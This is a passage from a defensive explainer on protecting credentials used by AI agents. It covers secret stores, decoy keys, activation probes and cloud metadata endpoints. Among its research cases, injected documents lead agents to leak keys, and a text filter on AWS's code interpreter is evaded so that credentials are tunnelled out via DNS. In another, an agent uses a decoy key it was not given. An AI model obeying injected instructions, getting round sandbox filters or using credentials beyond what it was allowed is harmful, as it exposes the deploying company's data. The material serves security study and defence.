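An access policy lists which identities may read which secrets. The order-lookup tool might be allowed to read only the orders password, and the payment tool only its accounting token. If a developer lets one identity read everything, whoever controls that identity can get all the company's passwords from one place.

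The audit log records the caller, time and outcome of each request. After a leak, the log helps investigators find out which programs had the secret, but it cannot show what a program did next. For example, it may show that the invoice agent read the password at 9:04, but not that the agent printed it at 9:05.

Rotation replaces a secret with a new one, both in the store and at the system that accepts it. If the store rotates a password every 30 days and thefts happen at random times, a stolen copy keeps working for 15 days on average. Some stores can create a new credential for each request, which shortens that period much more.

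A secret store would have prevented many of the leaks described above. Developers would have had no reason to write keys into the 107 skills with hardcoded credentials. A password would not need to sit in a configuration file where an agent could find it, and after a leak the company could replace it in one place instead of searching a dozen programs for old copies.

### The first credential

A program needs a credential to prove its identity before the store will release anything. If the developer saves this credential in a file beside the program, anyone who reads the file can open the store. Engineers sometimes call this the "secret zero" problem. Adding a second store doesn't solve it, because the program would need a credential for that one too.

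Even the crude solution leaves the company with one exposed credential to protect instead of twenty, and the company can set the store to accept that credential only from certain machines. A better solution is to have the platform that runs the program confirm its identity. A cloud provider already knows which machine it started and which execution role the customer attached to it. The program can get temporary credentials for that role from the provider and present them to the store, so nobody has to put a password on the machine.

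But the provider usually confirms the identity of the machine or service, not what each piece of code running there is meant to do. If the harness and the model's code share a machine and a role, both can generally access the store.

### Why an authorised session can still leak

If METR's researcher had kept the API key in a well-run secret store, and the agent's software had fetched it at the start of each session, the key would still have been in the session when the thief asked for it. The agent could have revealed it just as easily, and the store's log would have recorded a normal read by an authorised program. Rotating the key would not have helped much either, because the thief had a way back into the machine and could have collected each new key.

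A secret store controls who receives a secret but not what happens to it after delivery. If the invoice agent has a tool that returns secrets from the store, the password enters the model context and can again leak by any route. If the harness places the password in an environment variable, any code the agent runs can print it. In both cases, an attacker who controls the session can obtain any secret the policy lets the session read, including those the current task doesn't need.

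The arrangement works much better if the store releases the password only to the order-lookup tool, running on a separate machine under its own identity. With an agent, the important choice is which program receives the password, and a company can buy an excellent store and still choose the wrong one.

### Decoy secrets

Since some secrets will leak anyway, defenders also try to detect leaks. A decoy secret, or canary, is a credential that no legitimate program should ever use, so any attempt to use it suggests a theft. Moore's planted secrets worked this way.

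Decoy keys can raise the alarm very quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a set of fake machines that offered decoy Amazon keys to anyone who looked for them. Over six days, one operator took 53 of them and tried to use each on Amazon's cheapest generative model within ten seconds of taking it. The operator's script also looked for the settings files of popular AI coding tools. Seventeen sets of keys went to a single machine in one visit. If one of those had been real, the thief would probably have been using it before anyone read the alert, so the response has to be automatic.

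*Optional Traps* (2026) tested a gateway that offered decoys to a group of attacking AI agents and automatically cancelled an agent's access the first time it used one. The gateway cut off three agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them the decoys, then refused their next 58 requests while other agents kept working. The trial was small, and elsewhere in it the attackers failed for unrelated reasons, such as running out of time or requesting an address that didn't exist.

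The trap also caught the one legitimate agent. The agent had the correct key in its prompt, but it found the decoy on a debugging page, used that instead and lost its access. A human employee who knows which key is theirs has little reason to try another. AI agents evidently do this sometimes, which weakens the assumption that only a thief would use a decoy.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple model of how much protection decoys offer inside a session. Suppose the model context contains *m* real secrets and *k* decoys, and an attacker who can't tell them apart gets the agent to reveal one. If the detector misses a revealed decoy with probability β, the chance of catching the attack is

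k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With one real password, three decoys and a 1% miss rate, the chance is 0.75 × 0.99, or about 74%. If the context contains no real secrets, *m* is zero, the chance rises to 99%, and the attacker steals nothing of value. Decoys therefore work best in sessions without real secrets. They are least effective when the surrounding text shows which password is real, for example by stating which one opens the orders database.

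### Output filters and activation probes

An output filter searches text for anything that looks like a credential before the text leaves the session. It works well against accidents, such as a token in debugging output. Chen and colleagues recommend putting one between program output and the model. But a deliberate attacker can get past a filter by asking for the secret in a disguised form, as Guan did with GitHub's scanner.

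An activation probe is meant to detect the theft earlier. While a language model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. Chauhan and Revankar recorded activations in the last quarter of the model's layers for ordinary prompts, then measured how far each new prompt's activations departed from that baseline. The probe uses activations at the end of the prompt because this type of model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the password cannot reflect an attacker's instruction that comes later. The probe runs before the model writes its first word, so disguising the output has little effect on detection.

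On a mixture of public prompt-injection tests, the methods performed as follows. The false alarms come from harmless prompts for similar tasks.

| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search for decoys in the output | 30% | 0% |
| Output filter | 55% | 8% |
| Input filter | 60% | 15% |
| Decoy search and input filter | 82% | 15% |
| Activation probe | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full system without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
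| Full system | 94% | 1.8% |

The full system also keeps a running score of how much each conversation has revealed, to catch an attacker who extracts a password one character at a time. In 50 invented conversations of this kind, the score caught 90% of the attacks, compared with 6% for decoys and 12% for a standard safety filter that judged each reply separately. It missed some attacks in conversations that ended early, and an attacker could reset the score by starting a new session.

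A system with a 94% detection rate can still raise mostly false alarms. If an agent handles 10,000 requests a day and ten are attacks, the system would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 180 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twenty would be real. If the system blocks every request it flags, about 180 legitimate jobs would fail each day. If it only notifies somebody, that person will probably soon stop reading the notifications.

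The results also come from small open models under controlled conditions, where the researchers knew the credentials' locations. A company that rents a model from a provider normally can't see its activations, so it couldn't use the probe and would get a result closer to 71%. The prototype doesn't check the inputs that a model passes to its tools, which Chauhan and Revankar call a "severe structural blind spot". An agent could leak a password by putting it in the address of a web page it fetches, even if the password never appears in a reply.

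## How does a cloud metadata endpoint hand out credentials?

A metadata endpoint gives programs on a cloud machine the first credential they need, for example to open a secret store. Without one, a company with five hundred machines might store on each a copy of the same long-lived key, which everyone is afraid to replace. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the endpoint instead supplies temporary credentials that are replaced frequently.

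### From a role to a working credential

Suppose the manufacturer runs its invoice agent on a machine rented from AWS and keeps the invoices in AWS's file storage. The agent's software gets access to them as follows.

1. An administrator creates a role and lists what it may do, such as read the invoice files.
2. The administrator attaches the role to the machine at launch, which makes it the agent's execution role.
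3. The agent's software needs an invoice. AWS's programming library sends a web request to 169.254.169.254, the endpoint's address inside the machine.
4. The endpoint returns temporary credentials for the role, which consist of a key identifier, a secret key and a token, along with an expiry time.
5. The library uses them in a request to the storage service, which checks the role's permissions and returns the file.
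6. The library returns to the endpoint for new credentials before the old ones expire. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* promises a new set at least five minutes before then.

The developer never handles a key, and the library does all the work from step 3 onwards.

Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure use the same address. Google's endpoint returns a single bearer token, and the sample token in Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* lasts 3,599 seconds. By default, the token carries every scope the administrator gave the machine. A program can request a narrower token, but this offers little protection because a thief can request the full one.

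The address provides some protection because it is in the link-local range, and internet standards forbid machines to send traffic for that range to a router. Ullrich (2026) explains in *Simple Scans for Cloud Metadata Service* that, as a result, an attacker elsewhere on the internet can't connect to the address, and a provider can reuse it on every machine without interfering with customers' private networks.

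### Any program on the machine

The endpoint usually identifies only the machine, which for a cloud customer is normally a rented virtual machine (VM). Microsoft states the resulting assumption in its documentation: "the trust boundary is the VM itself". Any software inside the VM may request secrets, and the customer is responsible for containing software that shouldn't have them.

The invoice agent's machine might run a PDF converter, a backup tool, the harness and a script that the model wrote thirty seconds ago. All four can collect the same credentials. This design was reasonable when one company had chosen every program on the machine, but it is much less suitable for a machine that runs newly generated code.

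Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* warns that the service "is not a channel for sensitive data" because every process on the machine can use it. Yet the service also issues tokens for the machine's identity, which are highly sensitive. The warning makes more sense as advice to customers to assume that any process on the machine can get those tokens.

### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a program already running on a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, so the attacker doesn't need to run their own program on the machine.

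Suppose the manufacturer's website lets each supplier enter the web address of its logo, and the server fetches the picture. A dishonest supplier enters the address of the metadata endpoint instead. The server sends the request from inside the machine, so the endpoint returns the role's credentials. If the server then sends what it fetched back to the supplier, the supplier gets the credentials.

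The server is a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler, because it uses its privileged network position for an outsider. AWS's documentation warns customers about software that makes requests for other people, including web proxies and services that check the code of web pages.

### The Capital One breach

The best-known case dates from 2019 and involved Paige Thompson, a former Amazon systems engineer. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes how she scanned AWS customers' servers for misconfigured web application firewalls. A web application firewall is supposed to block harmful requests to a website, but the misconfigured ones let outside commands reach the servers.

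Thompson's commands obtained credentials for the customers' accounts or roles. She used them to list the files in each customer's cloud storage, then copied the files that the credentials let her read. On or about 22 March 2019, she sent the command that copied Capital One's data to her own server in Seattle.

*United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's opinion on her sentence, describes how Thompson scanned millions of addresses, took credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30 of them. The data stolen from Capital One included personal information on 98 million Americans. Thompson also used stolen credentials to start servers in customers' accounts and mine cryptocurrency at their expense. The court put the total damage at $40 million or more.

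Neither court document names the metadata endpoint, but Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) attributes the breach to SSRF through a firewall that could reach it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Penetration Testing the Capital One Breach* likewise describes a misconfigured proxy that exposed temporary credentials from its metadata service.

Krebs also reports that Capital One's firewall had permission to list and read the files in any of the company's storage areas, though a firewall has little obvious need to read credit card applications. If the firewall's role had been narrower, Thompson could have stolen the same kind of credentials but reached almost no data with them. The Ninth Circuit notes that she downloaded data only where the credentials permitted it, which may partly explain why she took data from 30 organisations and not all 200.

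Capital One learned of the theft from a security professional whom Thompson had messaged about it in June 2019. The credentials she used were temporary, but a thief who can reach the endpoint again can collect new ones.

### AWS's second version

In November 2019 AWS released IMDSv2, a new version of its Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint. In the original version, a program gets the credentials by sending one GET request, the type a browser uses to load a page. The logo server in the SSRF example sends this type of request.

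With IMDSv2, the program first sends a PUT request, a type normally used to upload data, and receives a secret token. It must then include the token in a header, a labelled line sent with a web request, each time it asks for metadata or credentials. AWS calls this a session token, but it is unrelated to an agent's session. The token lasts for up to six hours and works only on the machine that requested it.

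AWS added two more safeguards. The endpoint refuses to issue a token if the PUT request has an X-Forwarded-For header, which proxies commonly add to record the original sender's address. The reply containing the token also has a hop limit, normally 1. Each device that forwards a packet lowers its hop count by one and discards it if the count reaches zero, so a reply with a limit of 1 can reach a program on the machine but can't be forwarded any further.

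| Requirement | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| PUT request for a token | SSRF in which the attacker can choose only the address; most misconfigured web application firewalls | Proxies and firewalls that forward every type of request |
| Token in a header | SSRF in which the attacker can't add headers or read the first reply | An attacker who can control both requests and read the replies |
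| No X-Forwarded-For header | Misconfigured proxies that add this header | Proxies that pass requests on unchanged |
| Hop limit of 1 | Machines misconfigured as routers, network firewalls or VPNs, which would carry the reply to an outsider | Programs running directly on the machine |

IMDSv2 requires a secret rather than a simpler fixed header because AWS found many SSRF flaws that let the attacker add any header, and anyone can look up a fixed value in the documentation. The attacker therefore has to send an unusual type of request, read the secret in the reply, and send a second request with the secret in the right place.

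A critique published on dotat.at on the day of the release argued that proxies and firewalls exist to forward requests, and many forward PUT requests along with the rest. If such a proxy also adds no header, the same misconfiguration leads to the same theft. AWS had already addressed this objection in its announcement, citing an analysis in which the vast majority of firewall products and misconfigurations did not permit PUT requests.

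Both can be right, since AWS described how often the check works and the critic described cases where it fails. But AWS gave no figures, and the indictment doesn't show whether Capital One's firewall would have forwarded a PUT request. IMDSv2 would probably have stopped many of Thompson's attempts, but perhaps not the one on Capital One.

The critic also complained about adoption. AWS left the original version switched on to avoid breaking old software. A machine that accepts both versions has no more protection from SSRF than before, because the attacker can use the old one. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* (2023), as many as 93% of AWS machines still didn't require IMDSv2 in September 2022, almost three years after its release.

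### Google Cloud and Azure

Google and Microsoft require a fixed header on every metadata request. Google says its header shows that the sender meant to request metadata. If an attacker can make a server send a request but can choose only the address, the request lacks the header and the endpoint rejects it. Azure also rejects any request with an X-Forwarded-For header.

These checks are weaker than IMDSv2 against an attacker who can add headers. For example, a firewall that forwards requests unchanged would forward the fixed header too. But the checks apply to every machine, while AWS customers had to opt in to IMDSv2. The critic on dotat.at judged the three providers about equal in 2019, which seems fair for what customers were running, though not for the designs.

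Google has since made smaller changes. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting metadata server access issues* states that its endpoint has rejected badly formatted headers since January 2024. On some machines, Google also offers a preview of an encrypted connection to the endpoint that requires the program to present a certificate. But the unencrypted connection provides all the same information, so adding the encrypted one doesn't keep anyone out.

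Microsoft has gone further and addressed the trust assumption. Shaik (2025), in *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)*, announced a feature that can check which program is making a request. The Guest Proxy Agent, which runs on the machine and shares a secret with the metadata service, intercepts each request, identifies the program and user that sent it, and checks them against a list of those permitted. If they are on the list, the agent uses the secret to sign the request. The metadata service rejects requests without a valid signature, so a program gains nothing by avoiding the agent.

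Shaik calls this a "default-closed" model, a term that could make customers overconfident. According to Microsoft's documentation, the metadata service remains open to all users by default, even with the feature on. The feature blocks requests that bypass the agent, but the agent allows requests from all users until the customer writes a narrower list. Shaik recommends recording which programs use the endpoint, then building the list from those records and enforcing it. The feature is optional and doesn't yet support some common systems, such as Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.

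### Containers

According to Unit 42's *Cloud Cybersecurity Research*, a program in a container, which is an isolated environment that shares a machine with others, can by default contact that machine's metadata endpoint. The program can therefore get credentials for the machine's role, which may have far wider permissions than the container's job requires. This includes code generated by an agent, which developers often run in a container on the assumption that it can't reach anything outside.

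IMDSv2's hop limit can prevent this, partly by accident. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* explains that the trip into a container counts as an extra hop, so with a limit of 1 the token may never arrive. (EC2 is AWS's service for renting machines.) This also breaks legitimate programs in containers, so AWS suggests either passing the settings they need directly to the container or raising the limit to 2.

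With a limit of 2, the reply can reach a container, where code written by a model can receive it as easily as the company's own software can. A limit of 1 protects the container only if the administrator has also switched off the original version, because the limit applies to the reply to the PUT request and the original version doesn't use one.

### Defaults in 2026

New AWS machines don't all start with the same protection. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* says that the settings a customer chooses at launch override the account's default, which overrides the default of the image, the template from which the machine starts. If none of these specifies a version of the metadata service, the machine accepts both.

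According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, machines started from Amazon's own Linux image, AL2023, require IMDSv2 by default, but their hop limit is 2 so that containers can use the endpoint. These defaults protect well against simple SSRF but poorly against code in a container.

In November 2023 InfoQ reported that AWS would make IMDSv2 the default on new machine types from mid-2024. AWS's table of defaults doesn't distinguish between machine types, so an administrator should check whether IMDSv2 is "Required" or "Optional" on each machine. Changing the account's default affects only machines launched afterwards. For older ones, an administrator can write a policy that rejects credentials obtained through IMDSv1, because AWS marks each set of credentials with the version that delivered it.

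Google and Azure each require a fixed header by default, but any program on the machine can still request credentials. Azure suggests that customers who don't want this use the machine's own firewall to limit which processes can contact the endpoint.

Attackers still look for unprotected machines. On 19 August 2026 Ullrich, who works for the security training institute SANS, reported a widespread scan that sent web servers a request naming AWS's credential address, in the hope that some server would fetch it. The scan didn't seem to target any known flaw. It used the one-step method of the original version, so it could succeed only on AWS machines that still accept that version. Such a scan takes so little effort that attackers might run it even if few of these machines remain, since finding a single one with a powerful role could make it worthwhile.

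### Code that can follow the protocol

IMDSv2 and the fixed headers work because an attacker who uses SSRF usually controls only part of a request, but an agent may give an attacker much more control over it.

If the invoice agent has a tool that accepts a web address and returns the page, a forged invoice can contain an instruction to fetch the metadata address. The tool sends a plain GET request, which Google's and Azure's endpoints reject, as does an AWS endpoint that requires IMDSv2. These checks protect the tool for the same reason they protect the logo server. If the tool also lets the model choose the request type and add headers, that protection largely disappears.

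The checks offer no protection if the agent can run code on the machine. The code can send the PUT request, read the token and put it in the next request, as AWS's library does. No proxy adds a header, and the reply doesn't have to leave the machine. An attacker doesn't need to know the protocol, because the library follows it for any program that calls it.

Microsoft's feature is the main exception, because it checks which program sends the request. Microsoft says it is particularly concerned about services that load untrusted code into a machine, as many agents do. But the list of allowed programs helps only if the operating system can tell the harness from the generated code. If both run in the same interpreter under the same user account, a rule that admits the harness may also admit the generated code.

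A company can also switch the endpoint off. This is the simplest remedy on a machine that only runs generated code, because nothing there should need the cloud's credentials. The machine in the invoice example is harder to fix, because the harness gets its access to the invoice files through the same endpoint. The company could move the generated code to a separate machine that has no role attached. That machine's endpoint could still describe the hardware and the network, but it would have no role credentials to give out.

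## What happened when AI agents could reach metadata endpoints?

Cloud providers now sell services that run generated code, so a company doesn't have to set up a separate machine. The company still chooses which role to attach, and the provider decides what else the code can reach. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at several security firms examined two of these services, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Google's Vertex AI. In both, code running inside the service could get working credentials from a metadata endpoint.

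### A sandbox with a role inside it

AgentCore is AWS's platform for building and running agents. Its Code Interpreter runs model-written code, for example to add up the columns of a spreadsheet. Each session gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine that AWS destroys when the session ends. If the customer attaches an execution role, a metadata endpoint inside the microVM supplies the role's credentials, at the same address as on Amazon's ordinary machines.

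The customer also picks a network mode. Public mode gives the code internet access, and VPC mode connects it to a private network that the customer controls. According to AWS's original documentation, sandbox mode offered "complete isolation with no external access". A customer who believed this might attach a powerful role, assuming that stolen credentials could not leave the sandbox.

Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes a simple way to get credentials out of a sandboxed code interpreter on AWS. The researcher had permission to run code in the interpreter and noticed that the code could read files in S3, AWS's storage service, through the normal programming interface, so the credentials for the interpreter's role had to be somewhere in its microVM. AWS refused to run code that mentioned the metadata endpoint, but it only searched for fixed pieces of text, which the researcher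 easily got around. The endpoint returned the credentials, and the interpreter passed them back to the researcher as ordinary output.

The sandbox blocked connections to most AWS services, so many of the role's permissions were useless inside it. They still worked from the researcher's own computer, because the network restriction applied only to code running in the sandbox and the credentials could be used from anywhere.

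This kind of theft is also hard to notice. Sonrai Security found that, by default, AWS doesn't record who runs code in an interpreter, and that anything a thief does with the credentials appears in the logs under the interpreter's name.

AWS replied that access to the endpoint was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for giving their interpreters suitable roles. It also published a new documentation page. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials", whatever the network mode.

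AWS has a point, because its ordinary machines have always worked this way and software that uses S3 needs a source of credentials. But the phrase "complete isolation" had given customers a reason to be careless about roles, and the new page helps only the customers who read it.

### Name lookups that left the sandbox

The Sonrai researcher could read the interpreter's output, but an attacker who hides instructions in an invoice usually can't, because the output goes to the company. The attacker therefore needs another way to get the credentials out. Two firms independently found that this can be done through DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses.

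When a program looks up a domain name, the query eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner, who can record it. Code can therefore send data out by looking up a name that contains the data, and the server can send instructions back in its answers. Security engineers call this DNS tunnelling. Sandbox mode blocked ordinary connections to outside addresses but still looked up outside names.

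BeyondTrust (2026) found this first. Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reached the same result after noticing that the metadata included an address for uploading log files to AWS storage. A machine has to look up the storage service's name to upload files there, so the researchers tried looking up a name unrelated to AWS. That lookup also worked, and they then sent a placeholder word to a domain they controlled.

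BeyondTrust built a full remote-control channel on the same principle. The researchers used this channel and the interpreter's role to list the account's storage and read invented customer records, API keys and revenue figures.

The two reports to AWS overlapped:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the DNS route |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS puts a first fix into service |
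| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 reports the DNS route and a weakness in the metadata endpoint |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it will change the documentation instead |
| 28 January 2026 | AWS promises Unit 42 internal improvements |
| 14 February 2026 | New agents start with a stricter metadata endpoint |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes |
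| 7 April 2026 | Unit 42 publishes |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the DNS route |

AWS told BeyondTrust that its services were operating as expected and that sandbox mode needed DNS to reach S3. That would explain lookups of S3's name, but the sandbox also looked up other domains. AWS did block the tunnelling a month after BeyondTrust published.

### The missing session token

Unit 42 found that the metadata endpoint did not require the session token that IMDSv2 had introduced six years earlier.

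The lack of a session token requirement hardly mattered in Code Interpreter, as Unit 42 acknowledges, because code running there could request a token and then use it in a second request. It mattered more in AgentCore Runtime, which runs the customer's own agent software. Outsiders aren't supposed to run code there, so an attacker would probably have to rely on SSRF, and requiring a session token stops many such attacks. The researchers showed that the endpoint answered without a token. They described the SSRF attack as a possibility but did not demonstrate it on a vulnerable agent.

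Their conclusion combines both findings into one attack, in which code collects credentials from the unprotected endpoint and sends them out through DNS. The attack depended on the DNS route, but the missing token only saved the attacker one step.

Since 14 February 2026, every newly deployed agent has required a session token for metadata requests. New interpreters and browsers also require one in accounts that had never used these services. In other accounts, interpreters and browsers accept requests with or without a token by default. Agents deployed before 14 February also accept both until their owner changes a setting that AWS documents in *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*.

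### A test in late April

*AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) reports a test from 26 April 2026 in which a cloud engineer ran the same code in all three network modes. Sandbox mode no longer resolved external domain names. It still resolved the names of AWS services, but of those tested, only S3 accepted a connection. The metadata endpoint rejected the one-step request but still issued session tokens, so code in the sandbox could presumably still collect the role's credentials.

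The code may still be able to send the credentials out through S3 if the role can write to an attacker's bucket. Gebala did not test this, but recommends a narrower role because a network rule that blocked S3 would also block the agent's work.

According to BeyondTrust's dates, AWS closed the DNS route on 15 April, after Unit 42 published on 7 April and before Gebala's test. This timing suggests a simpler explanation than Gebala's, which was that AWS had closed the route before Unit 42 published. Gebala also wondered whether Unit 42 had really tested public mode.

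VPC mode produced a surprise. Gebala's private network had no connection to the internet, yet code inside it could still look up outside names. By default, such a network sends its lookups to a resolver run by Amazon, which passes them on to the outside world. AWS had recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation, together with a DNS firewall that filters lookups. When Gebala added a firewall that permitted only Amazon's names, the outside lookups failed. A customer who had followed only the first half of AWS's advice would by then have been more exposed to DNS tunnelling than one who had stayed in sandbox mode. (The whole experiment cost eight cents, so it is cheap to repeat.)

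### Four kinds of resource, one credential design

Code Interpreter and Runtime get their credentials the same way as two other parts of AgentCore: Harness, a ready-made agent loop built on Runtime, and Custom Browser, which lets an agent operate a web browser. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* shows how to read the role's credentials in all four.

The attacker in this research already has an identity in the company's AWS account, such as an employee or an intruder with an employee's login. In Runtime and Harness, the attacker needs only one permission to run commands with full administrative rights inside the microVM where the agent runs. The commands never pass through the model, so the agent's instructions and filters don't affect them. In Code Interpreter the attacker submits code, and in Custom Browser they control the browser from outside through its automation connection.

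The session token stops none of this. BeyondTrust's sample log entry dates from late May 2026, three months after AWS introduced the stricter default.

An attacker who can also create resources and assign roles to them can set up a new interpreter with the most powerful role that AgentCore is allowed to use, even if no existing agent has that role.

Stolen credentials help an attacker only if the role has privileges the attacker lacks. AWS advises customers to give a resource no more privileges than the people who can invoke it have. An insider who steals the credentials then learns nothing they couldn't already look up. But the advice is hard to follow because people often build agents to do things their users can't. A junior clerk at the manufacturer might be allowed to start the invoice agent but not to read every order in the database. For such an agent, the company has to control who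 can run commands in the agent's environment, as well as who can talk to it.

### Google's default service agent

Agent Engine, part of Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform, runs customers' AI agents on machines that Google manages. Unless the customer chooses otherwise, an AI agent there runs under a service agent, which is a type of account, not an AI agent. Google creates and manages this account so that one of its services can work with a customer's resources.

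Two researchers at the security firm XM Cyber found that people with few permissions could take over these accounts. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, started from an identity that could update an existing agent. They replaced the agent's currency-conversion tool with one that gave them control of the machine. Once somebody used the tool, they could ask the metadata endpoint for the service agent's token. With that token an attacker can read the users' chats with the agents, the agents' saved memories and the files in the project's storage. (A project is the unit into which Google Cloud groups a customer's resources.)

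Shparaga and Hasson's second route required even less access. It went through Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads large AI jobs over a group of machines. Using an identity with the platform's Viewer role, which is supposed to be read-only, they could open a command line in Google's web console with full administrative rights on the group's main machine. From there they collected the token of a different service agent, which could read and write the project's storage and BigQuery databases.

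Google told them that the services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team to decide whether to change anything. Google's response is arguably reasonable for the Agent Engine route, because permission to update an agent is permission to change its code. It is much harder to defend for a read-only role that gives access to an administrator's command line.

For *Double Agents* (March 2026), Unit 42 researchers wrote a malicious agent and deployed it in Agent Engine themselves. One of the agent's tools requested the service agent's credentials from the metadata endpoint and returned them in the agent's reply. The researchers could then use these credentials to read every file in the customer project's storage.

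The credentials also gave access to some of Google's own systems. The researchers downloaded software images from private Google repositories that an ordinary customer account could not open, and found others that they hadn't known about. In the project where Google ran the agent, they found deployment files that named further internal storage, but Google's permissions blocked them when they tried to open one of those storage areas. Google said that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering the images that customers run, which would have limited an attacker to studying Google's code.

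### Why the tokens could not open the mail

The service agent's token had very broad scopes, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, which are all part of Google Workspace. Customers could not edit these scopes. But Unit 42 did not get into any Workspace data, because Google makes two separate checks.

A request must pass two checks to succeed. The token's scopes must cover the service, and the account behind the token must have permission to use the data. Administrators grant that permission through Google's identity and access management system (IAM). The service agent's token passed the first check for Gmail but failed the second because the account has no permissions for Workspace by default.

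In the Ray case, by contrast, the service agent's role allowed it to issue tokens for other accounts, which could have let an attacker reach more valuable ones. Shparaga and Hasson found that Google refused because the stolen token's scopes did not cover this.

In each case, one narrow setting made up for a broad one. Having both settings is therefore useful, but it doesn't justify leaving either one broad. If an administrator later gave the service agent access to Workspace data for a legitimate purpose, a stolen token could use that access immediately because its scopes already allow it.

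Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and has since changed the process for deploying agents. It recommends that customers replace the default service agent with a custom service account that has only the permissions the agent needs.

### MCP servers that fetch any address

An agent can reach the metadata endpoint without running code, because an MCP server that fetches web pages may also fetch that endpoint.

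The best-known example is Microsoft's MarkItDown, which converts documents and web pages into Markdown, a format that models read easily. According to Socket's *markitdown-mcp*, its MCP server has a single tool, which accepts any web address or local file address. In January 2026 the security firm BlueRock reported that the tool would fetch an AWS machine's role credentials. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* adds that this works only if the machine accepts the original version of the metadata service.

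In ordinary SSRF, the attacker often has trouble seeing the server's reply. A conversion tool routinely returns the reply to the model, so the credentials end up in the model's context, where an injected instruction could get the model to send them elsewhere.

OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* reports a related problem on developers' own computers. While the MarkItDown MCP server is running, any malicious program on the computer can use it to read files outside the project, including login keys, AWS credentials and source code. A program running under the developer's own user account could normally read those files anyway, so the problem is more serious when a program has restricted access and could use the server as a confused deputy to read files it can't open itself.

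Microsoft told OX Security that the server works as designed. It said BlueRock's finding posed no significant risk to customers because a user would have to misuse the feature deliberately. MarkItDown's documentation, as reproduced in TypingMind's *MarkItDown*, does warn that the software can reach whatever its process can reach, and tells developers to check their inputs.

This defence works for a programming library, where a programmer decides what to convert. In an MCP server, the model supplies the address, which may have come from a stranger's document, so an attacker can exploit the server without anyone else deliberately misusing it. Mohiuddin makes the same argument in draft security advice for MCP and concludes that a server must treat every input from the model as untrusted.

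MarkItDown is not unusual:

- Tenable (2025) reported SSRF in a Microsoft server meant only for looking up Microsoft's own documentation.
- Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* found it in a server for Atlassian's workplace software with more than four million downloads, where anybody on the same network could exploit it without logging in.
- GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) describes a page-fetching server that could return cloud credentials or save them to disk. The advisory mentions machines on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but its example uses Amazon's address, and the other two providers' endpoints reject requests without their fixed header.

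It is unclear how common the flaw is. BlueRock scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and classed 36.7% as "potentially vulnerable", according to Security Horror (2026). CloudSEK repeats the figure without the word "potentially", but the share that is actually exploitable could be much lower. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* reports that when researchers checked flaws an AI tool had flagged in MCP code, they found only 4.1% exploitable. That study covered other kinds of flaw and used a different method, so its figure can't correct BlueRock's, but it suggests that a scan may overstate the problem several times over. A server that fetches any address also poses no risk of this kind if it runs on a machine with no role.

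### Insider, malicious agent or injected document

The attackers in these findings start with different kinds of access, so a company may be exposed to one kind of attacker and not another. News reports tend to describe all the findings as ways to "hijack an AI agent".

The insider attacks are the best demonstrated. Sonrai Security, BeyondTrust in its work on the four resources, and Shparaga and Hasson all started with some permission in the customer's cloud account and ended with a working credential. None of them had to fool a model, so their attacks would work equally well on an agent that never reads outside text. A company can largely prevent these attacks by limiting who may update its agents or run code in them.

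Unit 42 itself deployed the malicious agent in its Vertex AI demonstration, but a company could deploy one by accident if it installed an agent that somebody else had built. A malicious software package would have a similar effect. BeyondTrust points out that an attacker might compromise any of the more than 270 third-party packages in Code Interpreter, but it did not test this.

An injected document is the main danger for the invoice agent, but the evidence for it is the weakest. In the MarkItDown case, BlueRock's researchers gave the tool the metadata address themselves rather than through an injected document. BeyondTrust came closest to testing injection, with a spreadsheet containing instructions meant to make an agent analysing it write the remote-control code into its own program. BeyondTrust describes controlling the sandbox in detail, but doesn't name the model or say how often a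 model followed the instructions. The demonstration shows what an attacker could do after a successful injection. The chance of success depends on the model and the setting, as the very different rates in Shah's tests and in Anthropic's system cards show.

### Comparing the remedies

The researchers and providers recommend five main remedies, which act at different points in the theft.

| Remedy | What it takes away | What an attacker may still do |
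|---|---|---|
| Attach no role | The credentials | Misuse any data the session gives the code |
| Block the route to the endpoint | Access to the credentials | Use any route the block missed |
| Use a custom service account | Permissions the agent doesn't need | Steal the token and use the remaining permissions |
| Restrict DNS | One way to send stolen data out | Use the session's output, S3 or another permitted connection |
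| Put fixed functions behind a gateway | Credentials in the session, and free choice of operations | Misuse the functions |

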